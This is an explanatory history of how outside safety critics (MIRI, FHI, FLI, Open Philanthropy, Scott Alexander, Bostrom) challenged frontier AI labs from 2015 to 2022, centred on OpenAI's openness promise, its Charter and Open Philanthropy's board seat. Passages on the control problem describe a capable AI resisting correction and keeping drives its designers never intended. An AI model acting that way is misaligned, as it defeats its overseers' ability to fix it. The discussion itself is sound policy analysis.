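# Public criticism of frontier AI labs by outside safety groups, 2015 to 2022

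## The labs, their outside critics and how criticism could reach them

Between 2015 and 2022, a few nonprofits, academics and independent writers publicly criticized the organizations building the most capable artificial intelligence, chiefly OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which are now usually called frontier labs. The critics took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They thought AGI could do enormous good or end in catastrophe, depending on how its developers went about it. They did not oppose AI itself, but they objected to labs that promised to publish their research openly, trained ever larger models, or had no convincing account of how they would control a very powerful system.

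It is hard to tell whether any of this changed what the labs did. Critics and lab leaders often belonged to the same community, labs rarely explained their decisions fully, and when a lab did what its critics wanted, it usually had other reasons for doing so.

### The three labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest of the labs, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Google set up an AI ethics board after the purchase, but neither company would say who sat on it. Google then funded DeepMind's growth. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reported that DeepMind lost £476.6 million in 2019, the year Google forgave it a debt of £1.1 billion. DeepMind spent £468 million on staff and related costs in 2019 and had around 1,000 employees by late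 2020, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its founders wanted to build a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and they promised to share their work. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that its funders had committed $1 billion. Responding to a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had received under $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else. It also quoted an email in which Musk had pressed for the billion-dollar figure "to avoid sounding hopeless". This is only OpenAI's side of the dispute. By the same account, its leaders had concluded by early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Musk left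 in February 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a company inside the nonprofit that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI briefly warned about the damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly", and hoped that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The word "safely" appears in the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, but is missing from the version now on OpenAI's site. OpenAI made more definite commitments in its 2018 Charter. It committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe, and also to staying at the cutting edge of what AI can do, arguing that advocacy alone would not be enough.

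Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy; at least nine more OpenAI employees joined them, as AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported. Anthropic (2021) raised the $124 million in its first funding round and promised large AI systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It raised another $580 million in 2022, when it had about 40 staff. Anthropic argued then that large models change in sudden ways as they grow, so researchers have to study safety on large models, which was also a reason to build the systems its critics worried about.

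### The critics and who paid them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is older than any of the labs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first stated purpose was to build a friendly, self-improving AI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in 2013 and turned to mathematical research, and Nate Soares became its director in 2015. The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were early funders. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. Its largest grants over the next five years came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and in 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million in cryptocurrency.

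The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology author and benefactor of the university. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Donations rose after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though a university hiring freeze left much of the second grant unspent. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak and closed in April 2024.

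The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, did more convening and campaigning than research of its own. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, announced the gift that paid for its first grants to AI safety researchers. The institute was still tiny in 2016. It had a communications staff of two, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support* records a $100,000 grant toward its running costs.

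Open Philanthropy was a different sort of critic because it had money to give. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It began funding AI safety in 2015, alongside global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It reported that year that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

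LessWrong is a web forum with no single position on the labs. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 with his own posts from *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI had launched in 2006. MIRI counted the forum among its accomplishments for 2009 and recruited from its readers. By 2018 a team separate from MIRI ran the site. That team also built the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical researchers. Much of the criticism of the labs appeared on these two sites.

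Most of these groups were very small compared with the labs. DeepMind spent nearly £1.3 million a day on staff in 2019. FHI's £13.3 million would have covered about ten days of that, and the $7.7 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2020, MIRI's largest grant up to then, would have covered less than five. FLI later became an exception. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a large amount of joke cryptocurrency, which he expected to sell for $10 million to $25 million. FLI sold the coins for roughly $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026). That was about four times what Anthropic raised in its first round. But the money came near the end of the period, and for most of it the critics had little besides their arguments and the people they knew.

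### Alignment, capabilities, takeoff and races

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding results they can measure, rather than programming the behavior directly. A system may therefore learn behavior that earns the reward in training but departs from what was intended in a new situation or as the system becomes more capable. MIRI was writing about this problem at length as early as 2001, when, in Open Philanthropy's judgment, very few others were paying it much attention.

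Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer. Many of the critics considered the balance between capabilities and safety research the most important fact about a lab. When OpenAI launched, Soares expressed hope in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) that it would produce alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research". Six years later Soares added a correction, because the sentence could be read as welcoming both kinds of research. Soares had meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organization that might also do a good amount of alignment work.

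The labs disputed that safety and capabilities work could be separated. OpenAI called the separation a "false dichotomy" in *Planning for AGI and beyond* and said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This view is partly convenient for a company that sells capable models, but some outsiders agreed with much of it. Open Philanthropy's staff thought in 2016 that safety research would probably go best when closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning, and they considered MIRI's distance from the field a weakness.

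Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. People call it "hard" if it is sudden and "soft" if it is gradual. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated hard and soft takeoff at length on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. If takeoff is soft, developers can release a system, see what goes wrong and repair the next one. If it is hard, they may get no second attempt, so they need a worked-out plan beforehand. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment and no longer does.

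Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work so they don't fall behind. Suppose two labs each believe that whoever builds AGI first will take most of the reward. If one stops for six months of testing, it alone is set back by the delay, while everyone benefits from a safer system. If its rival doesn't stop too, the testing may achieve nothing. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a contest in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Sandberg describes as showing how winner-takes-all conditions push developers to rush.

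OpenAI accepted the worry about a race and promised in its Charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. (Its revised principles of 2026 drop the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.) A critic can cite the fear of a race to ask a lab to slow down, but the lab can cite the same fear to answer that slowing down would give the lead to somebody less careful.

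### Three channels of influence

Public writing, which included books, open letters, blog posts and long threads on LessWrong, was the easiest channel to use and left the best record. It could also harm the critics' own cause. In its 2016 assessment of MIRI, Open Philanthropy complained of the group's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" style, which it believed had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI.

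There was also a lot of private conversation, which is harder to trace. Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, soon after founding DeepMind. That same year, Dario Amodei joined Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, later the head of Open Philanthropy, on a phone call about MIRI's work. In 2016 Amodei was one of the technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought in prominent people who had shown no earlier interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, thought many of these people left taking the subject more seriously.

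Soares talked with Altman and with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, while they were still assembling their team. The public post that followed was warm, but in the 2021 correction Soares called a sentence in it misleading and described the real state of mind at the time as "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism". A critic's friendly public statement from these years is therefore weak evidence of what the critic thought, and even weaker evidence of what the critic told the lab.

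The last channel was money, which sometimes came with a board seat. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is the clearest example, because it put Karnofsky on the board. In other cases, the same few people backed both the safety groups and the labs. Musk paid for FLI's first grants and co-chaired OpenAI. Thiel supported MIRI for a decade and was among OpenAI's founding donors. Tallinn donated to MIRI and has been a director of FLI since its founding, as Future of Life Institute's *Finances* notes. He also led Anthropic's first funding round, in which Moskovitz took part. These ties got critics a hearing that their budgets alone could not have. They could also make a critic reluctant to speak, and an investor who wants a lab to be careful still has a stake in its success.

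### Four tests

It is easy to find a critic who urged something and a lab that later did it. To get from there to influence takes more, and four questions help:

1. Did the criticism reach the people who decide?
2. Did the lab's conduct then move in the direction urged?
3. Did the lab give the criticism as a reason?
4. Was there another sufficient reason, such as money or competition?

A meeting with a recorded date, a published reply or a critic on the board would answer the first question, but a widely read post would not, because its readers may all have already agreed with it.

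For the second question, conduct means what a lab published, released, built or paid for. A new statement of principles counts for less, because a lab can issue one without changing what it does. The question also somewhat undercounts slow influence, because a book that persuades a student who joins a lab five years later won't change what the lab does next month.

Labs' own explanations can overstate or understate their critics' influence. A lab may thank critics out of courtesy, or not mention them because it does not want to look as if it gave way. OpenAI credited its Charter partly to feedback from "many people internal and external", which acknowledges outsiders but does not identify any of them.

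The fourth question will weaken claims of influence the most. After early 2017 OpenAI's leaders believed they needed billions of dollars a year, and after March 2019 they had investors to repay. A company in that position has a commercial reason to withhold its best results, whatever anyone has said about the dangers of publishing them. Where that reason was enough by itself, a critic can fairly claim at most to have affected the timing of a decision or how the lab defended it.

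## Objections to OpenAI's founding promise of openness, 2015 to 2018

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, why people who feared powerful AI meant to give it away. The blogger Scott Alexander soon reprinted their answers in *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex post arguing against them. Musk had told Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number, especially if each one extended the will of an individual person. Altman feared a single organization with an AI vastly more powerful than any human. He expected OpenAI's own systems to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said they would be open source, so that everyone could use them and not "just Google". He promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

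Levy asked whether this would also help "Dr. Evil". Musk replied that the founders had debated the question quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would do the same. He thought one supreme AI would be much more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

In OpenAI's written announcement, a single word, "safely", qualified the hope for wide distribution and left OpenAI room to hold back something dangerous. Alexander's quotation of the sentence omits that word, and Altman's promise to Levy had no such condition. The critics were therefore attacking what the founders had said in interviews, which was more sweeping than what they had put in writing.

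### Alexander's argument

Alexander published his essay on December 17, six days after the launch. It begins with a fable about people who guard against a tyrant when an accident is the likelier danger. In the 1920s, some rich and learned people worry that one country will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world. They look for a bomb that nobody can monopolize, and find one that needs no uranium, only parts from a Model T engine. Any mistake in building it destroys the hemisphere. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

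Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex thought OpenAI was wrong to worry about Dr. Evil, who would use superintelligent AI to do harm. Nobody can use such an AI until someone works out how to control it, which Alexander considered so hard that he would be delighted if anyone managed it. He was more concerned about Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first and doesn't worry about losing control. Dr. Amoral's competitor, Dr. Good, will test a system for as long as it takes to be confident in it. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise equal. Dr. Good therefore needs a head start, which Alexander had hoped the best researchers would provide by joining the careful side. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that head start disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it while Dr. Good is still testing. Alexander warned that in a fully open field,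 the most careless person in the world sets the speed of AI research.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI goes from below human level to above it. If the change is slow, many groups will have systems of about the same strength and time to adjust them. Alexander granted that OpenAI's approach made most sense in that case. He worried about a hard takeoff, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. Very little time would then pass between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controlled any of them, so the number of people who had a copy would hardly matter.

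Alexander gave two reasons to expect a hard takeoff, neither of them strong. The first was that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. This comparison measures what people achieved, and much of that came from accumulated culture rather than better brains. Second, he suspected that the limits on human intelligence are mostly physical, such as the size of head that fits through a birth canal. Computers have no such limits, so once researchers had the basic principles, they might get from cow-level to human-level intelligence and far beyond just by simulating more neurons. This assumes that computing power is cheap enough for somebody to simulate ten times as many neurons whenever they like.

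The next objection was the control problem, also called alignment. Programs do what their instructions say, which is often not what the programmer meant. Google Maps still occasionally directed people over cliffs after years of work by very good engineers. Google can fix such errors because the program doesn't resist, but a much more capable AI might. It could understand that its designers never intended one of its drives and still have that drive. Tests on an AI with a cow's intelligence would also prove little about a superhuman one, which would have many more ways to cause trouble. Dr. Good would need to do a great deal of careful testing at the lower level, and openness takes away the time for it.

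Finally, Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex weighed the risk of extinction against the harms OpenAI hoped to prevent. He acknowledged that a company might dominate AI as Microsoft had dominated personal computing, but noted that competitors eventually got around Microsoft. The rich might get better AI than the poor, but software costs almost nothing to copy. A company that grew too powerful would face regulators and perhaps a breakup. It could escape them only if its AI became more powerful than the government before the government noticed, which would be a hard takeoff, the case in which he thought openness was most dangerous. The remaining danger was that a corporation would secretly take over the world. Alexander disliked the idea, but he would have preferred rule by Google's Larry Page to the likely destruction of the human race.

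Alexander's comparison omits the most awkward case for his argument, a slow takeoff in which control is difficult. He argued that openness could kill everyone if takeoff is fast and control is difficult, but that it prevents a monopoly if takeoff is slow and control is easy. He also dealt briefly with a fast takeoff in which control is easy, where Dr. Evil is a real threat and there is reason not to send him the research. In the case he did not discuss, the systems have serious flaws, but people have years to find them and may do so sooner if outsiders can examine the systems.

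A second copy of the essay, on the Future of Life Institute's website, is less cautious on one important point. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, stated outright there that we live in a world where AI goes from below human level to above it very quickly and very dangerously, while on the blog he only asked what would follow if progress were not slow and control not easy. The blog version is harder to refute, because someone who gives a hard takeoff only a one in ten chance can dismiss the flat statement but still has to explain why that risk is worth taking.

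Alexander noted that Musk, Altman and the investor Peter Thiel were involved in OpenAI, along with others who had read Nick Bostrom's work on AI risk, and he hoped they knew something he didn't. Conversations with people in the field had given him the impression that a race was speeding up, and he guessed that OpenAI was a desperate attempt by the careful side to catch up. He did not demand secrecy, but he hoped OpenAI's leaders would not skimp on safety research and would have some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

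### The arithmetic of many developers

Simple arithmetic can illustrate Alexander's fear of the most careless developer, though he gave no numbers himself. If each group able to build a very powerful AI has an independent 5% chance of running an unsafe one, the chance that at least one of n groups does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one group, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. The 5% is invented, but for any figure above zero the total rises with the number of groups, and openness increases that number. Openness might also make each group safer by letting them share safety methods. But for 20 groups together to be as safe as one group was alone, each group's risk would have to fall from 5% to about 0.26%.

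The assumption of independence fails if groups download the same code, because they also download its flaws. If all 20 run an identical design, either all of them are unsafe or none is, and the chance of trouble drops back to 5%. But if the design is unsafe, 20 unsafe systems start up together with no safe one to contain them, which was the protection Altman was counting on.

The calculation also treats every group as equally careful. If 19 of the 20 groups instead have a 1% risk each and the last has an 81% risk, the average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one unsafe system rises from 64% to 84%. Most of that risk comes from the one reckless group, as Alexander expected. If the groups are racing, each group's risk may also rise as more competitors arrive.

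Altman could have accepted all of this and still disagreed with Alexander, because Altman did not think one unsafe AI would be fatal if plenty of others were there to stop it. He may be right if AIs improve over many years, since a dangerous one would then face others of similar strength, but he is almost certainly wrong if one AI can leap ahead of the rest in a month. Much of the dispute about openness was about how fast AI would improve, and neither side had good evidence about that in 2015.

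### Bostrom separates the kinds of openness

Bostrom examined openness much more thoroughly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in *Global Policy* in 2017. He pointed out that openness comes in several kinds and in degrees. A lab can share its source code, its scientific results, its data, its safety techniques, its expectations about progress or its goals. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented much of their research at conferences and sometimes released the code. Even a very open lab could go further, for example by putting webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could follow meetings. When he used "openness" without qualification, he meant the prompt release of all relevant code and the free publication of algorithms and ideas.

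Bostrom was mostly in favor of openness in the near term. Many people can use the same software without using it up, so free release spreads existing techniques at little cost. The effect over a somewhat longer period is harder to predict, because companies may invest less in research if they can't profit from it. But that objection applies mainly to laws or norms that push every company to be open. A philanthropic lab that chooses to publish, as OpenAI had, probably speeds up progress. Bostrom thought faster progress was probably good on balance for now, since self-driving cars, for instance, might eventually prevent most of the estimated 1.2 million road deaths a year. He made some exceptions, such as autonomous weapons.

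He was much more worried about the long-term effects of openness, and considered two problems. One was the control problem. The other, which he called the political problem, was how to make sure that the people who control advanced AI use it for the common good. He expected openness to speed up AI modestly, leaving less time to prepare. He was more concerned that it would bring competitors closer together, because if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate one developer from another.

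He gave an example of why a close race is dangerous. Suppose that part of the control system can be built only after the rest of the AI is finished, and that building and testing it takes six months. A developer with a two-year lead has time for this, but one with a two-week lead doesn't, and may have to hand the lead to somebody less careful. Similarly, if a safety measure makes an AI run a hundred times slower, only a developer with a large lead can accept the slowdown. If enough groups are near the front, at least one of them will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

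A small model in Bostrom's notes, which he called too simple to be realistic, explains how openness brings more groups to the front of AI development. In the model, building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. In y years, a group of n researchers finds a given idea with probability 1 − e^(−rny), and finds all k with that probability raised to the power k. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea in the time available, which gives a group of ten a 65% chance. If three ideas are needed and everyone works in secret, the lone researcher succeeds 0.1% of the time and the group about 28%, so the group is some 276 times as likely to succeed. If two of the three ideas are already public, the chances are 10% and 65%, and the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore gives small groups a real chance,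 as OpenAI's founders wanted, including small groups that don't care about safety.

Bostrom also addressed Musk and Altman's defense of openness, quoting Musk's remark to Levy that the best protection against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". He agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize AI, which many people would count in its favor. But he doubted that a crowd of AIs would keep each other under human control, noting that competition among humans did very little to help other hominid species. He added that AIs built from shared code may share a flaw, and that a world with many independent powers may be unable to coordinate if some future technology favors attack over defense.

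His verdict on the long term therefore differed from one kind of openness to another:

| What a lab shares | Long-term judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, results and source code | Harmful close to advanced AI, much less so early on | A leader with close rivals can't pause |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if they don't give away much else | Outsiders can add work and spot mistakes |
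| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals who trust a lab have less reason to rush |

One of the main reasons for openness was to assure everyone else that they would share in the benefits. Nobody can rely on that assurance if a lab can withdraw its openness whenever it likes, which is a problem for any plan to publish while advanced AI is far away and close later. Bostrom saw the attraction of such a plan, since anything published early would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But he also noted that it may be easier to go from closed to open than back again, in which case a lab that starts open gives up an option it might want later.

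The paper's influence at OpenAI is hard to judge. Bostrom thanked all three founders of DeepMind for their comments, but none of OpenAI's. He also thanked Paul Christiano and Miles Brundage, who both joined OpenAI around this time, so his ideas could have reached it.

### The case for openness

People who took AI risk seriously disagreed about whether to publish research. MIRI had publicly welcomed OpenAI. Some of the best arguments for openness come from the critics' own analysis.

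In Alexander's story, secrecy protects Dr. Good's lead, but the leader could just as well be Dr. Amoral, and secrecy would then keep others from noticing what he is doing. Bostrom added that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because an AI that can't do a task fails visibly, while an unsafe one may look fine until it's too late. Outsiders are a check on this self-deception, and they may care more about safety than the developer because they don't share in the profits. A lab might reply that it is unusually public-spirited and that outside contributors would only dilute this, but Bostrom observed that most groups will think this about themselves whether or not it's true.

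Openness can also make a race less intense, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to cut corners to win. This only works if they believe the promise, so the difficulty about closing later applies here too.

Alexander also passed over the political danger rather quickly. He relied on governments to restrain a company that became too powerful, but the government might be the one that controls the AI. Rule by a company's founder might also last longer than past dictatorships, which ended partly because dictators died and their soldiers and officials deserted them. A ruler with superintelligent AI might not need soldiers or officials. Anyone who thinks such a regime could last indefinitely won't agree that it is a lesser danger than extinction.

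The case for openness also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of people die each year, so people alive now would gain a lot if superintelligence arrived sooner and cured diseases or slowed aging. Bostrom thought this could favor openness for someone who gives priority to existing people. But if future generations count equally, a few years' delay is unimportant compared with the risk of losing the whole future.

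These arguments support publishing the sort of research OpenAI was doing in 2016, when the large companies already published a great deal and OpenAI's papers could not have increased the number of dangerous competitors by much. They do little to support publishing the design of a system that is almost an AGI, which Altman had also promised to do.

### An email from DeepMind

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's leaders within about two weeks, sent by their chief competitor, Demis Hassabis. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reprints the correspondence from a trial exhibit that OpenAI's side entered into evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Earlier releases had blacked out the sender's name.

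On January 2, 2016, Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk about interviews in which Musk, Altman and others at OpenAI had praised open-source AI. He presumed Musk realized that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety. He wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous", linked to Alexander's essay for some of the more obvious ones, and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

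Musk forwarded the message six minutes later to Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research. Sutskever replied within the hour. He accurately summarized the essay's argument that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He did not dispute this. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. The published chain contains no reply to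 Hassabis.

The criticism reached the people who made the decisions, and at least one of them understood it. Alexander's essay most likely led OpenAI's leaders to spell out a reservation they already had. Altman had written to Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to. On November 20, four weeks before the essay, he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. His proposal, in an email that OpenAI published in December 2024, is very close to the process for withholding results that Alexander hoped for. Sutskever wrote as if he were explaining what the name had meant all along, and he gave no sign of having just changed his view.

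Who delivered the argument also mattered. A critic with no lab had written it, but it took a lab's chief executive, Hassabis, to put it to OpenAI's founders and ask for an answer. Hassabis had been talking with safety researchers for years and had every reason to be sincere. But he also ran the leading lab, and by Bostrom's reasoning the leader has the most to lose when everybody shares their algorithms. OpenAI's founders regarded DeepMind as the danger they were there to counter, so if they had accepted the argument, it would have been despite who was making it. Seven weeks later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Internal Tech Emails.

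The public learned of the exchange only in March 2024, when OpenAI used it to defend itself against Musk. OpenAI argued that Musk had always understood that its mission did not require it to open-source AGI, and quoted Sutskever's lines and Musk's "Yup" as proof. The quotation in the body of the post stops just before the parenthesis about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* cited that parenthesis as evidence that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. This goes a bit too far. Sutskever gave recruitment as the reason for sharing everything at first, but in their emails before the launch the founders worried a great deal about who would control AI, and they had no reason to pretend to each other. Still, recruitment was a real motive. Bostrom had observed that talented young researchers like to publish because it makes their reputations,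 so a lab that wants to hire them has a reason to be open that is unrelated to altruism.

When Musk's case came to trial in 2026, one of his lawyers told the jury that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology as its founding charter required (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The email matters more than the verdict for the history of the criticism, because it shows that two weeks after Alexander wrote, OpenAI's leaders were already much closer to their critics in private than their interviews suggested.

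### From private reservation to the 2018 Charter

OpenAI's leaders were soon willing to admit some of this to outsiders. In March 2016 Brockman got Musk's approval for an answer to a fact checker at *Wired*. The answer was that OpenAI thought it best to give its research away in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

The position became official in the OpenAI Charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison 2026). OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing in the future and make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. The Charter repeats the position in Sutskever's email of 27 months earlier, but omits his remark about recruitment. It also matches Bostrom's case for less openness about the science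 and more about safety. The resemblance may reflect Bostrom's influence, but people who had thought about the same problem for two years could also have reached this position independently.

The main rival explanation is money. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large clusters of computers were less important. By June 2017 he thought that what mattered was the size and speed of experiments. A month later he asked to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected this to cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs. He saw reason to believe that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. The emails, which OpenAI released to show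 that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, leave little doubt that the company's leaders expected to need investors well before they wrote the Charter.

Sutskever had written about becoming less open a year before OpenAI's leaders understood what AGI would cost, so the need for money cannot explain where the idea came from, but it may explain why they committed to it in 2018. The new importance of hardware slightly weakened the safety argument for secrecy, since an algorithm is less useful to a careless group that can't afford the computers. But it strengthened the commercial argument, since OpenAI now needed investors.

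OpenAI measured itself against Google from the start. At first this competition was a reason to publish, because OpenAI couldn't match the salaries at large companies but could offer researchers freedom to share their work. Once it had a strong team and needed an advantage in hardware, publishing was less useful. Theft was also a concern. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely, and proposed that OpenAI add a for-profit company in 2018 and at some point become a government project.

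OpenAI did not explain whether "safety and security concerns" meant Alexander's careless developer, Musk's Chinese spies or both. In April 2018 it was still publishing most of its work, and it did not hold back a major model on safety grounds until GPT-2 the following year. OpenAI now agreed with its critics in principle, but they could not show that they had brought this about. Some of them were still not satisfied. Yudkowsky, for example, was still attacking the original promise of openness in 2021.

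### The promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that was ahead, and to help it instead. This was an unusual promise for a company. It addressed the race that Alexander and Bostrom feared, because a careful leader whose closest rival has promised to help has time for Bostrom's six months of testing. OpenAI gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

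The Charter's promise of assistance had weaknesses from the beginning. OpenAI itself would decide whether a competitor was sufficiently aligned and careful, just when OpenAI had the most to lose. It would also need to know that the competitor was within two years of success. The Charter predicted less publishing, which would make the promise harder to keep because labs that publish less are harder to judge in these ways.

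On April 26, 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes the Charter's promise. Altman instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is wider than the old promise in that it involves governments and suggests that OpenAI itself might wait, but it does not specify what would trigger such collaboration or commit OpenAI to give up its own attempt for the sake of a safer one. Altman also undertook to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not mention the promise in the post or explain why it is missing. OpenAI left the Charter, including the promise, on its website after the new principles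 appeared, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

Altman kept the original argument for openness in a different form. He still warned that a handful of companies might control superintelligence, and still wanted to put AI in the hands of as many people as possible. In 2015 he had meant that anyone could build on OpenAI's work. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that he now meant access for users, and did not offer competing providers as the alternative to concentrated power. Providing access through OpenAI's service answers Alexander's objection fairly well, because customers can't remove the AI's safeguards and run it on their own supercomputer. It does much less to address the danger Altman had described to Levy, of a single organization having an AI far more powerful than anyone else's.

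## Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat at OpenAI, 2017

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years. As part of the arrangement, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and began overseeing the lab's safety and governance work with one other director. Until then, outsiders who disliked OpenAI's plans had mostly written essays or talked to its leaders privately. Open Philanthropy tried to influence the lab from inside, and by early April other people worried about AI were criticizing the foundation for this.

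### The case for a partnership

In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) expected general support to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It did not claim that OpenAI was short of money. It wanted a close relationship with one of the few organizations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it counted two, OpenAI and DeepMind. It expected such labs to determine whether there was a good place to do safety research, whether other researchers respected that work, and who shaped the policy debate if transformative AI came soon.

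Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, intensive analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with a larger proposal. The grant was general support, so OpenAI could also spend it on capabilities research, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged was most of the lab's work.

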